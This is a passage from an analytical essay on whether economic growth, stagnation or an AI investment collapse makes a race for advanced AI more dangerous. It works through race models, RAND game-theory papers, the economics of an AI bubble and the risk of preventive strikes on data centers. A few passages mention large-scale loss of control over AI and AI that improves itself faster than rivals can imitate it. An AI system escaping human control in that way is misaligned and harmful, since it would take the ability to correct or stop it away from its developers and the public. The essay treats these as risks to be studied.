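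Thiel seems to see the problem. In the Hoover interview he said that growth would solve our problems if it was not inflationary, cancerous or apocalyptic. This leaves open whether growth from AI would be apocalyptic. In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he said that competition with China would make AI "even more dangerous". He also suggested that stagnation had partly protected the world, which might have blown itself up if weapons, aircraft and nuclear reactors had kept improving as fast as before.

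### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed nearly the opposite view in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He asked whether a slower economy would leave more time to develop "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals remain good for people as it improves itself.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on how research can be divided among people. Ten people can test ten designs at once, but they cannot always finish a proof ten times faster, because each step may depend on the one before. Yudkowsky thought that safe AI would need more of this step-by-step work, while unsafe AI could come from many teams combining pieces and adding computing power. Growth pays for more researchers and more computers, so it would help the unsafe projects more. He said he would rather have the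 deadline in 2055 than in 2035. He did not recommend deliberately slowing the economy, which he thought would be risky and ineffective.

The computer scientist Wei Dai illustrated a related worry with numbers. Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that people do 10 units of unsafe AI work and 1 unit of safe AI work a year. With no growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35. In both cases only 100 units of safety work are complete by then, so growth alone does not change which kind of AI arrives first. But it gives people less time to notice the problem and move researchers to safety, which Dai thought was the main hope.

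Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Yudkowsky's conclusion relied on five claims, including that advanced AI would come soon and that safety work would be unusually hard to divide. He gave none of the five more than an even chance. He guessed that a 1 percent rise in economic productivity would make the future only 0.00002 percent worse through this effect, and he thought the benefit of reducing the risk of war would be several orders of magnitude larger.

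Christiano argues that growth speeds up what people are trying to do, such as research and education, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. This argument does not depend on prosperity making anyone peaceful. If income grows 2 percent a year, it doubles in about 35 years, during which about 18 interstate wars would start at the rate Clauset found. At 4 percent, it doubles in about 18 years, and about nine wars would start. For the faster growth to bring more wars before a given level of technology, it would have to more than double the number of wars per year. Boehmer's finding could therefore be true without refuting Christiano.

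This is a count of wars on the way to a milestone, which is the relevant count if the worry is that a war will break out before people have made AI safe. It does not mean that people living through faster growth will see fewer wars in their lifetimes. Yudkowsky answered that somewhat slower growth does not obviously lead to world wars. He also accused Christiano of making a simple argument look improbable by splitting it into many parts.

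Other commenters worried about how a poorer or more hostile world would build AI. One thought high growth with total peace would be much safer than low growth with war, because a company might be satisfied with a limited tool while a nation at war would not. Another expected voters in a slump to take more technological risks to restore growth and to listen less to people warning about AI. A third suggested that a cold war between the United States and China could slow growth but speed up research with military uses. If so, slower growth might not even delay advanced AI.

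Later events have supported that last point. Spending on AI has risen many times faster than the world economy, so general growth is a poor guide to how soon advanced AI will arrive. Yudkowsky and Dai both became less sure of their original view during the discussion, but neither abandoned it.

*Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* reverses Thiel's order, arguing that the world should first become more peaceful and democratic because advancing technology before then may do more harm than good. This can work only if peace can come before the growth that technology brings, which Thiel would deny.

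### Faster growth and total risk

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell defend growth more carefully in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They find that speeding up technology often lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever destroys civilization, even if it raises the risk in the next few years.

One reason is that some technologies are dangerous until people have a defense against them. Suppose the world has weapons that carry a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and that a defense will exist once technology is twice as advanced. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the defense takes about 70 years to arrive, and the total risk is about 30 percent. At 4 percent a year, it takes about 18 years, and the total risk is about 9 percent. Stopping progress would leave the yearly risk in place forever, and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

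The other reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. Someone earning $10,000 a year may badly need $1,000 of it, while someone earning $100,000 can give up that amount more easily and has a better life to protect. A sensible government therefore gives up more consumption to reduce risk as incomes rise. Aschenbrenner and Trammell show that the yearly risk then tends to rise at first as technology advances and later fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists have found for pollution.

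This conclusion is conditional, because faster growth can raise the total risk if governments spend far too little on safety or if speed itself creates enough danger. Both seem possible with AI. A company or country that expects to lose its lead may spend little on safety however rich it is, and faster development leaves less time to find faults before people start to rely on a system.

If AI is dangerous mainly when someone first builds it, building it sooner does not reduce the danger. A 10 percent chance of disaster would come earlier, and would be higher if researchers needed the extra years to reduce it. Building AI sooner would still shorten the time the world spends at risk of nuclear war, if AI makes nuclear war less likely.

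Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model also concerns faster technology in general. Speeding up AI alone may bring the dangerous systems sooner without bringing the defenses much sooner. The model therefore supports growth more clearly than it supports Thiel's view that slowing AI is the greater danger.

### Economies that do not grow

Post-growth economists reject the first step of the argument. They think rich countries can live well without growth, and many think environmental limits will require them to. Most agree with Thiel that an economy designed for growth becomes unstable when growth stops. Herman Daly, who developed the idea of a steady-state economy, compared a growth economy to an airplane, which falls if it stops moving forward, and a steady-state economy to a helicopter, which can hover.

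The hardest problem is unemployment. If each worker produces 2 percent more each year and total output stays the same, employers need 2 percent less work each year. Either 2 percent of workers lose their jobs, or everyone with a 40-hour week works about 48 minutes less a week. The Canadian economist Peter Victor simulated shorter hours for Canada in *Managing Without Growth* (2008). In his model, growth gradually stopped while unemployment and poverty fell, because people worked fewer hours and the government spent more on the poor. In a 2016 article, Victor and the British economist Tim Jackson used another model to show that slower growth need not increase inequality.

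These models show that a peaceful economy without growth is possible in theory. No large modern country has deliberately tried one, and Victor's version requires voters to accept redistribution when, according to Friedman, they are least willing to share. It also leaves out rival countries. If one great power stops growing and another does not, the first declines relative to the second, and relative decline is more closely linked to preventive war than low income is.

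Richard Heinberg, an American writer on energy, argued in *The End of Growth* (2011) that oil depletion, environmental damage and debt were about to end growth whether people wanted it or not. He expects a shrinking economy to bring more conflict between rich and poor and between countries competing for resources. Like Thiel, he thinks scarcity is dangerous, but he focuses on limiting the conflict rather than restoring growth. His proposals include sharing what remains more equally and building local groups whose members help one another.

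His timing was wrong, since world output per person is now about a fifth higher than in 2011. But his question matters even to people who expect growth to continue, because a country can suffer a long slump for reasons that AI cannot fix. Evidence from the 1930s suggests that government responses affect whether hardship leads to extremism. Governments can already use measures such as unemployment benefits and bank rescues, while the growth from AI is a forecast.

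### What the argument would need to show

Part of the decision is how much risk people should accept for higher incomes. The economist Charles Jones studied this in 2023 using an example where AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. According to Clancy's *When Technology Goes Bad*, people would run the AI for 40 years if each doubling of income added the same amount of happiness. They would become more than 50 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

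The result depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. A simple version ignores the 2 percent growth without AI and assumes that people today value a year of life at six times their yearly spending. A 1 percent chance of death is then as bad for them as losing 6 percent of a year's spending. This is less than the 10 percent they gain, so they start the AI. If each doubling of income is worth only half as much as the one before, the value of further growth soon falls below the harm from the risk, and they stop after about four and a half years. By then they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a total risk of about 4 percent.

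Thiel adds that refusing the growth is also dangerous, because stagnation brings violence. To justify taking more risk with AI on those grounds, one would have to show that slowing AI would cause stagnation, that stagnation would make large wars more likely, and that preventing those wars would outweigh the added danger from AI.

Suppose the chance of a war between great powers is 0.5 percent a year, and stagnation would raise it by half, to 0.75 percent. No study has established an effect of that size, and Boehmer's results suggest the opposite. Over 40 years, the risk would be 26 percent with stagnation and 18 percent without it, so growth would lower it by 8 percentage points. If such a war would kill a tenth of humanity and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, then, counting only lives, that reduction would justify at most 0.8 percentage points of extra risk of an AI catastrophe.

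Most proposals to slow AI would delay growth for some years rather than end it. If a ten-year delay caused stagnation throughout, it would add about 2.4 percentage points to the risk of war. On the same assumptions, avoiding that increase would justify at most 0.24 percentage points of extra extinction risk from developing AI faster. Someone who thinks ten more years of safety research would reduce extinction risk by one percentage point should prefer the delay, even if they accept everything Thiel says about growth and war.

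## What economic decline would do to a race for advanced AI

Even if a slump barely raises the risk of war, it could make AI more dangerous. A government whose people are getting poorer may want the growth and power from advanced AI so badly that it hurries and skips precautions. Or it may run short of money and slow down.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it ends in a disaster equally bad for every team.

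A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win only by going below 0.3. With enmity of 0.4, letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the other team, and overtaking is worth just under 0.30, so it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, staying behind would be worth 0.36 and overtaking almost 0.40, so the other team would overtake. The leader therefore cannot go above 0.5 without losing.

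If enmity is 0.8 instead, the other team gets only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 from letting a leader with a safety level of 0.5 win, but still almost 0.30 from overtaking. The leader has to cut its safety level to 0.25, where both choices are worth 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

In general, let s be the leader's safety level, L its lead and e the enmity. The other team gains nothing by overtaking when s − L = s(1 − e), which gives s = L/e. This matches the paper's formula, which caps safety at 1. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution.

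| | Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Enmity doubles | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Lead halves | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 88% |
| Lead doubles | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, between 0 and 1. Two teams have a 35 percent chance of disaster if their enmity is 0.4, and a 59 percent chance if it is 0.8. Five teams with enmity of 0.4 have a 60 percent chance, because the top two of five are usually closer in capability than two teams alone would be.

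The model shows which changes make a race more dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or safety on these scales. The teams also choose only once, so the model leaves out whether rivals can observe each other and coordinate over time, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out.

### Enmity and the value of winning

In this model, a government's enmity is the gap in value between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster, so it depends on the prize as well as on any hatred of the rival. A government that values building advanced AI first at 100, a rival building it first at 60 and a disaster at 0 has an enmity of 0.4.

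Suppose a slump makes growth more urgent. If only the winner of the race would get that growth, the value of winning might rise from 100 to 150 while the value of losing stays at 60. Enmity then rises to 0.6, and with a lead of 0.2 the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.33. But if the winner would sell its AI to everyone, the slump might add 50 to both values, making them 150 and 110. Enmity then falls to 0.27, and safety rises to 0.75. A more urgent need for growth therefore makes the race more dangerous only if the loser expects to be shut out of that growth.

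There seems to be no study of whether economic decline makes governments care more about whether a rival wins. The nearest evidence is that voters have given more support to the far right after financial crises. But British and French voters wanted to avoid conflict during the Depression, and Soviet leaders became more conciliatory as their economy stagnated. Any link between decline and hostility is conjecture, and decline could either increase hostility or reduce it.

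The idea that a bigger prize makes competitors hurry has more support, though mostly from theory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming human experts in every field. With inputs from a published scenario, the companies in the model finish this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power to use for research, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 percent.

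Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the hazard by 0.083. If a company's only reason to hurry were impatience for its profits, and it ignored the danger it imposed on the other two, it would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075. The companies keep racing because slowing down would lower their own chances of winning the prize.

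Gan chose the strength of this contest to make the companies race as fast as the scenario assumed, so the figures are illustrations, not measurements. The argument still suggests that a slump would matter much more if it changed what the companies expect to win than if it made them more impatient. If a shortage of cash doubled their impatience, 0.0075 would rise to 0.015, which is still small compared with 0.083.

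### Research money and the size of the lead

Companies usually cut research spending in recessions, as American companies did in 2009, and governments may do the same when tax revenue falls. By Gan's formula, halving the computing power available for research would lengthen the 18 months to about 22 if computing power kept doubling every six months, and to about 45 if it stopped growing.

Slower progress gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but only if companies keep paying them to do so. In Gan's model, half of what a company learns about safety requires no dedicated computing power, so a company that cut its safety research entirely would still learn about safety at half the usual speed. It is unknown whether companies in financial trouble would cut safety research before other research.

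Decline can also end a race, as it helped to do when the Soviet Union retreated from the Cold War. A country that is far behind and getting poorer may give up, which lets the leader be more careful. But if the leading country declines, its lead shrinks, and the danger rises as much as if enmity had increased. If decline halved both countries' capabilities, the lead would also halve, and safety would suffer if cutting corners still saved as much time as before.

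The main direct evidence on leads comes from an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people played a simulated AI race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending in each round.

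Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both had just played safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The clearest pattern was that players copied an opponent who had just chosen Unsafe.

This fits the idea that a country losing ground takes more risks, but the evidence is thin. The experiment was designed to test whether the size of the risk or the players' attitudes to risk affected their choices, and neither clearly did. The analysis of race position was added afterward. Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. No player represented a country in a slump.

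Decline might also make countries more secretive, as the slump of the 1930s led them to close their markets. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams and enmity of 0.4, the average risk is 35 percent if the teams know each other's capabilities, 52 percent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own. A government that hides its research may therefore make its rival more reckless, but there is no evidence that slumps lead governments to hide AI research.

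### Two RAND models of the race

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a game between two countries. They object that Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out why countries invest. In their model, each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds advanced AI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because the AI is riskier.

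Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 20. Each country then expects the following.

| | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a normal pace | 60 | 16 |
| Accelerates | 64 | 40 |

Accelerating pays more whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 40, although both would get 60 at a normal pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

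(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With these numbers, the left side is 24 and the right side is 20. A slump that lowered A and B equally would change nothing, because only their difference matters. If the slump cut the advantage of being first from 80 to 60, the left side would be 18, and neither country would gain by accelerating alone. If desperation for growth raised the advantage to 100, the left side would be 30, and the temptation to accelerate would be stronger.

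Even when the advantage is small, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize ways for each country to verify what the other is doing. A slump could make this verification harder if it led governments to end inspections or scientific exchanges, though that is a guess.

In a longer version of the game, countries also earn money from ordinary AI while they wait for advanced AI. Let p be the chance that advanced AI does not arrive in a given round, C each country's return when both keep a normal pace, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, neither gains by accelerating alone as long as

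((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With the original numbers and p at 0.8, the left side is 1, so the normal pace must earn at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone. During a boom, investors reward whoever moves fastest, so F is probably larger than C. A collapse in investment would reduce F and probably raise p by delaying advanced AI, and both changes favor a normal pace.

The second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models a harsher rivalry between the United States and China, in which each can sabotage the other. In the model, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

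Suppose two rival countries' economies each grow 4 percent a year if both cooperate and 1 percent if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it grows 5 percent and its victim does not grow at all. A slump that takes 2 points off every figure does not change the choice, because a country still grows one point faster by sabotaging, whatever its rival does. The choice would change if sabotage slowed the saboteur's own growth enough to outweigh that gain, for example because it had come to depend on selling to its rival. But a government that had stopped expecting much growth might care more about staying ahead, which would make sabotage more attractive.

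The two papers reach different conclusions about what happens when countries face each other repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support cooperation if each country can detect cheating and punish it. In Root's model, repetition makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the option of striking first. Both papers find that cooperation becomes possible if the shared dangers are large enough. A slump would not obviously change those dangers, though it might change how much attention leaders give them.

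### A collapse in AI investment

A collapse in AI investment would affect many of these factors at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system could more easily spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the bank expects the largest data-center companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount. With chip makers and data-center operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

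Spending on AI depends on future sales that may not come. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, the economist Jared Bernstein puts the AI industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and thinks the industry would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment.

Economists disagree about how much damage a collapse of the AI boom would do. Paul Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, thinks it would almost surely cause a recession, followed by several years of high unemployment. But Jason Furman estimates that the United States imports about 75 percent of what it invests in data centers, so a cut would mostly reduce production abroad. The main damage at home would come from falling share prices. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of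 share value they lose. If shares fell by $3 trillion, spending would fall by about $81 billion, less than half a percent of yearly spending. Growth would slow but probably stay positive, unless a financial panic made things worse.

Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment, would probably suffer the worst losses. A collapse could therefore impoverish Taiwan, the most likely target of a Chinese attack, more than it would either of the two countries leading the race.

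The most immediate effect on the race would be a shortage of money. Ferguson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the only limits on the competition are financial and physical, including whether markets can supply up to $9 trillion over five years. Six large companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, but Gan points out that it does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. An economic collapse that hit every company would come closer to such a rule than any agreement so far.

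Economic decline would probably leave fewer competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from five teams to two lowers the average risk of an AI disaster from 60 to 35 percent when enmity between teams is 0.4. But the survivors might be desperate for revenue and release systems before testing them properly. They could also rent computing power cheaply from bankrupt data centers, much as internet companies used the fiber-optic cables left over from the 1990s boom.

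Governments may keep paying when investors stop. The Bank of England noted in *All chips in!* that several countries have made AI central to their economic and security strategies. But replacing private money would be expensive. Bernstein estimates that the industry plans to spend about $6 trillion through 2030, or more than $1 trillion a year, comparable to the whole American defense budget. US government debt held by the public is more than 100 percent of GDP, compared with about 35 percent before the 2008 crisis, according to Sky News Arabia's *ماذا لو انفجرت فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي في أميركا؟*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article.

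If American companies lost their funding while the Chinese government told its banks to keep lending, China could narrow the American lead just as the race became a contest between governments, which may be more hostile to each other than companies are. China's own debts and property losses make this less certain. Financial trouble could also encourage cooperation. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that Andrew Bailey, the bank's governor, called for countries to test new AI models together, and mentioned China in particular.

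### Whether military build-ups lead to war

If governments took over the funding, the race would look more like a military build-up. There is fairly good evidence that build-ups do not usually provoke wars, though many people fear they do. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found no rise in conflict in the first few years after a country increased its military spending. It used the Uppsala program's list, which includes conflicts much smaller than wars. The result is more convincing because governments often arm when they expect a war, which should make build-ups look more dangerous than they are.

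A 12 percent increase in military spending, about the size of a typical yearly change, went with a 2 percent lower chance of conflict ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26 percent of the years studied, so a 2 percent reduction would bring that to about 25.5 percent. The same increase went with a 3.6 percent lower chance of conflict in democracies and a 0.8 percent higher chance in autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that democracies more often arm to deter an attack, while autocracies more often arm to launch one.

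The reduction came from civil conflicts. One country's spending had no clear effect on conflicts between states. For pairs of countries, higher combined spending reduced conflict only when the count included indirect fighting, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, and that result rests on 61 conflicts. Higher spending also made wars deadlier. A 12 percent increase went with 1.8 percent more battle deaths a year, although the country that spent more lost fewer of its own people.

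These results make it less likely that higher government spending alone would turn an AI race into a war. But they concern ordinary changes in budgets, which shift the balance of power slowly. A government that expected its rival to have advanced AI within a year would face a much faster shift, and might consider attacking before the rival had it.

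## Countries that fall behind in advanced AI

A race for advanced AI could itself cause the decline that governments fear. A country might keep growing but fall far behind a rival that gets the technology first. A country that depends on exporting goods or services that AI can produce more cheaply might become poorer. Average income might also rise while most people's pay does not, which GDP per capita would not show.

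### When an early lead lasts

Electricity and computers spread from the countries that developed them, and several latecomers caught up. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modeled the conditions under which AI would not follow this pattern.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any work people can do. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in chips and data centers. Imitation narrows the gaps. But better AI is easier to put to use, wider use gives developers experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more data centers.

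Leave out the data centers for simplicity, and suppose that imitation closes 20 percent of the quality gap and 20 percent of the usage gap each year. If each gap also adds 10 percent of its own size to the other, both shrink by about 10 percent a year. If each adds 30 percent, both grow by about 10 percent a year. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so a leader that starts out 22 percent richer would be only 3 percent richer after twenty years if the gaps shrink, but more than four times as rich if they grow. In general, the lead grows if

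rs > mn

where r and s are the feedback rates (0.1 or 0.3 here) and m and n are the rates of imitation (0.2 each). If AI improves itself faster than rivals can imitate it, the quality gap widens on its own, and the lead grows even without feedback from use.

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about half the runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within twenty years, which requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead faded.

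These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for the strength of AI's self-improvement, so they are not probabilities. Each run drew a value at random from that range, and more than 60 percent of the range assumes that the quality gap widens on its own. About four in five runs with values from that part reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI can speed up its own development enough to stay ahead of imitators. The model also leaves out alliances and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI.

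Sytsma then tested a policy of denying the leader chips and slowing its data center construction, starting when the leader is five times as rich. The strongest version prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Acting earlier raised that figure to about 25 percent. A government that fears self-improving AI therefore has a reason to act early, while it still has little evidence.

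Self-improving AI would also shift power fast enough to create a serious commitment problem. Suppose two equally rich countries diverge at a steady rate until one is 100 times as rich as the other after ten years. The poorer country's share of their combined output would fall from 50 to 39 percent in the first year. If its chance of winning a war fell as much, that would be just enough for a preventive war in Powell's model when war destroys a tenth of what the countries are fighting over. Ordinary differences in growth shift the balance by about one percentage point a year.

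### From AI to power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes argues that a country with better AI still has to turn it into wealth and weapons. AI adds to a country's power only if it can do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which may not always be the case.

A better warship designed by AI still has to be built in a shipyard, and China builds more than half of the world's merchant ships, while the United States builds less than 1 percent. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) expect manufacturing and robotics to become the bottleneck as AI improves. American capacity in both is limited, while Chinese capacity is vast. The leader in AI might therefore gain less on its rival than its lead in software would suggest.

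Stokes lists five ways advanced AI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster growth, influence over what people around the world read and hear, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and effects on domestic politics. Losing control of AI, or political turmoil after mass layoffs, could weaken the country that develops advanced AI first.

It is also unclear whether China's leaders think they are losing. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan noted that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. He said the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power were all that mattered. But Stokes finds that human-level AI is not the guiding goal for China's AI industry that it is for Silicon Valley, though it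 is moving up the Chinese government's priorities. A government that cares more about using AI in factories than about building the most capable model may not see a gap in models as a threat to its survival.

### Countries that could become poorer

Most countries have no chance of building the most advanced AI and depend on those that do. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* compares the danger they face to the nineteenth century, which began with almost no income gap between the world's regions and ended with the industrial powers far richer than everyone else.

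AI is spreading faster than factories did, but unevenly. It reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70 percent of them are in developing countries. In some rich countries two-thirds of people use it, compared with about 5 percent in many poor ones. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, Africa and Latin America together have about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power.

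A country that adopts AI slowly becomes poorer only relative to others, unless it also loses income it already has. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, this could happen if automation let rich countries make goods more cheaply at home, reducing their need for low-wage workers abroad. Bangladesh would be exposed, since clothing brings in more than four fifths of its export income and employs about 4 million people. AI would also make some of Bangladesh's imports cheaper, but that would do little for garment workers who lost their jobs.

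There is no clear example of a country becoming poorer because it fell behind in AI. The closest evidence on what would follow comes from farm exports, which employ many people, as industries like clothing do. Civil wars start less often when farm export prices rise, so losing an industry like clothing would probably raise the risk of fighting within the country. The evidence gives less reason to expect the country to attack a neighbor. In 2024, protests that began over access to scarce government jobs brought down Bangladesh's government, but the country did not start a war.

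Countries that fall behind may have more reason to fear being attacked. In the nineteenth century Britain, France and other industrial powers conquered much of Africa and Asia. Conquest is now less profitable for rich countries, but Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that smaller states or armed groups could also outmatch countries without advanced AI. A great power might supply such a group with AI, or the group might steal it. Less advanced models may also be good enough for an attack even if they are too weak for defense.

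Countries that use foreign AI could lose access to it. A country can store oil or weapons, but it can't stockpile answers from an AI model, because each new question needs a running data center. When the United States cut off Japan's oil supplies in 1941, Japan had less than two years of oil left. A country whose hospitals and power grid ran on foreign AI would have no reserve. Few essential services depend on foreign AI so far, so losing it would do limited harm today. However, the US government temporarily blocked exports of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, in 2026, according to ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*.

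### Rising output and stagnant pay

Even in the leading country, most people could fall behind. Labor's share of income, the part that workers receive as pay and benefits, was already shrinking before today's AI. Sytsma cites a study that found labor's share of corporate income fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012.

AI could greatly speed up the decline in labor's share of income. If that share fell from 50 to 40 percent while a country's economy grew by 25 percent, total pay would stay the same. In Sytsma's model, where AI can do all work, 70 percent of income would eventually go to whoever owns the AI.

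Research on growth and war uses averages, so it can't show what would happen in a country whose average income grew quickly while many voters saw no benefit. Boehmer's results would suggest a higher risk of war there because of the fast growth, but the voters might behave more like people in a slump. Far-right parties have gained votes after financial crises, but most recessions have not led governments into war.

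A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would resemble an oil state. Its income would not depend on how productive its people were, so it might have less reason to consult them. Oil exporters get into military disputes more often than other countries. AI could make a government even less dependent on its people than oil does, because machines might also do the fighting. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI powerful enough to defeat other countries would give the people controlling it so much power at home that democratic checks and balances would probably end.

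Taxes and public spending could prevent much of this, as they did during industrialization in many countries. CNAS recommends programs to cushion the effects of AI on society. But workers won many of the earlier protections by striking and voting, and strikes lose their force if employers no longer need workers.

### Attacking to stop a rival

Katzke and Futerman write mainly about a race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. People who favor racing usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing self-defeating.

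Advanced AI would give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it could stop that power from retaliating with nuclear weapons. The nuclear power would foresee this and have a strong reason to destroy its rival's data centers and chip factories first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping that its rival would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons.

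They see three exceptions. The rival might not understand what the AI could do, the leader might keep the project secret, or the rival might still expect to win. The first two don't apply, because a government that did not understand AI's importance would not be racing, and such a project would be too big to hide. So the leader is safe from attack only while the race is close. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a big lead lets the leading team be careful, so it could make an accident less likely and an attack more likely.

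Burdette and Demelash conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. They consider how large and fast the expected shift in power is, whether an attack would work, how much it would harm the attacker, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway.

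A country about to fall behind in advanced AI would have to attack a stronger opponent while guessing at what the technology could do. A country that already had advanced AI would know, and might be able to attack with smaller losses. The most likely attacker would then be the richest country in the world, afraid of losing its lead. It would still be acting from fear of relative decline, but not because it was poor.

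The history of nuclear weapons is mostly reassuring. The United States had a monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet program, although some Americans urged it to. In the early 1960s it considered attacking China's program but decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

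Data centers are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during a war that had already begun. CNAS recommends that the US government rehearse a scenario in which China is close to human-level AI, to decide whether and when to intervene. It also recommends that the government prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stealing the technology is less dangerous than bombing data centers and reduces the motive to bomb them. Soviet spies in the American nuclear program probably sped up the first Soviet bomb by a year or two, shortening the American monopoly.

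### Reasons for doubt

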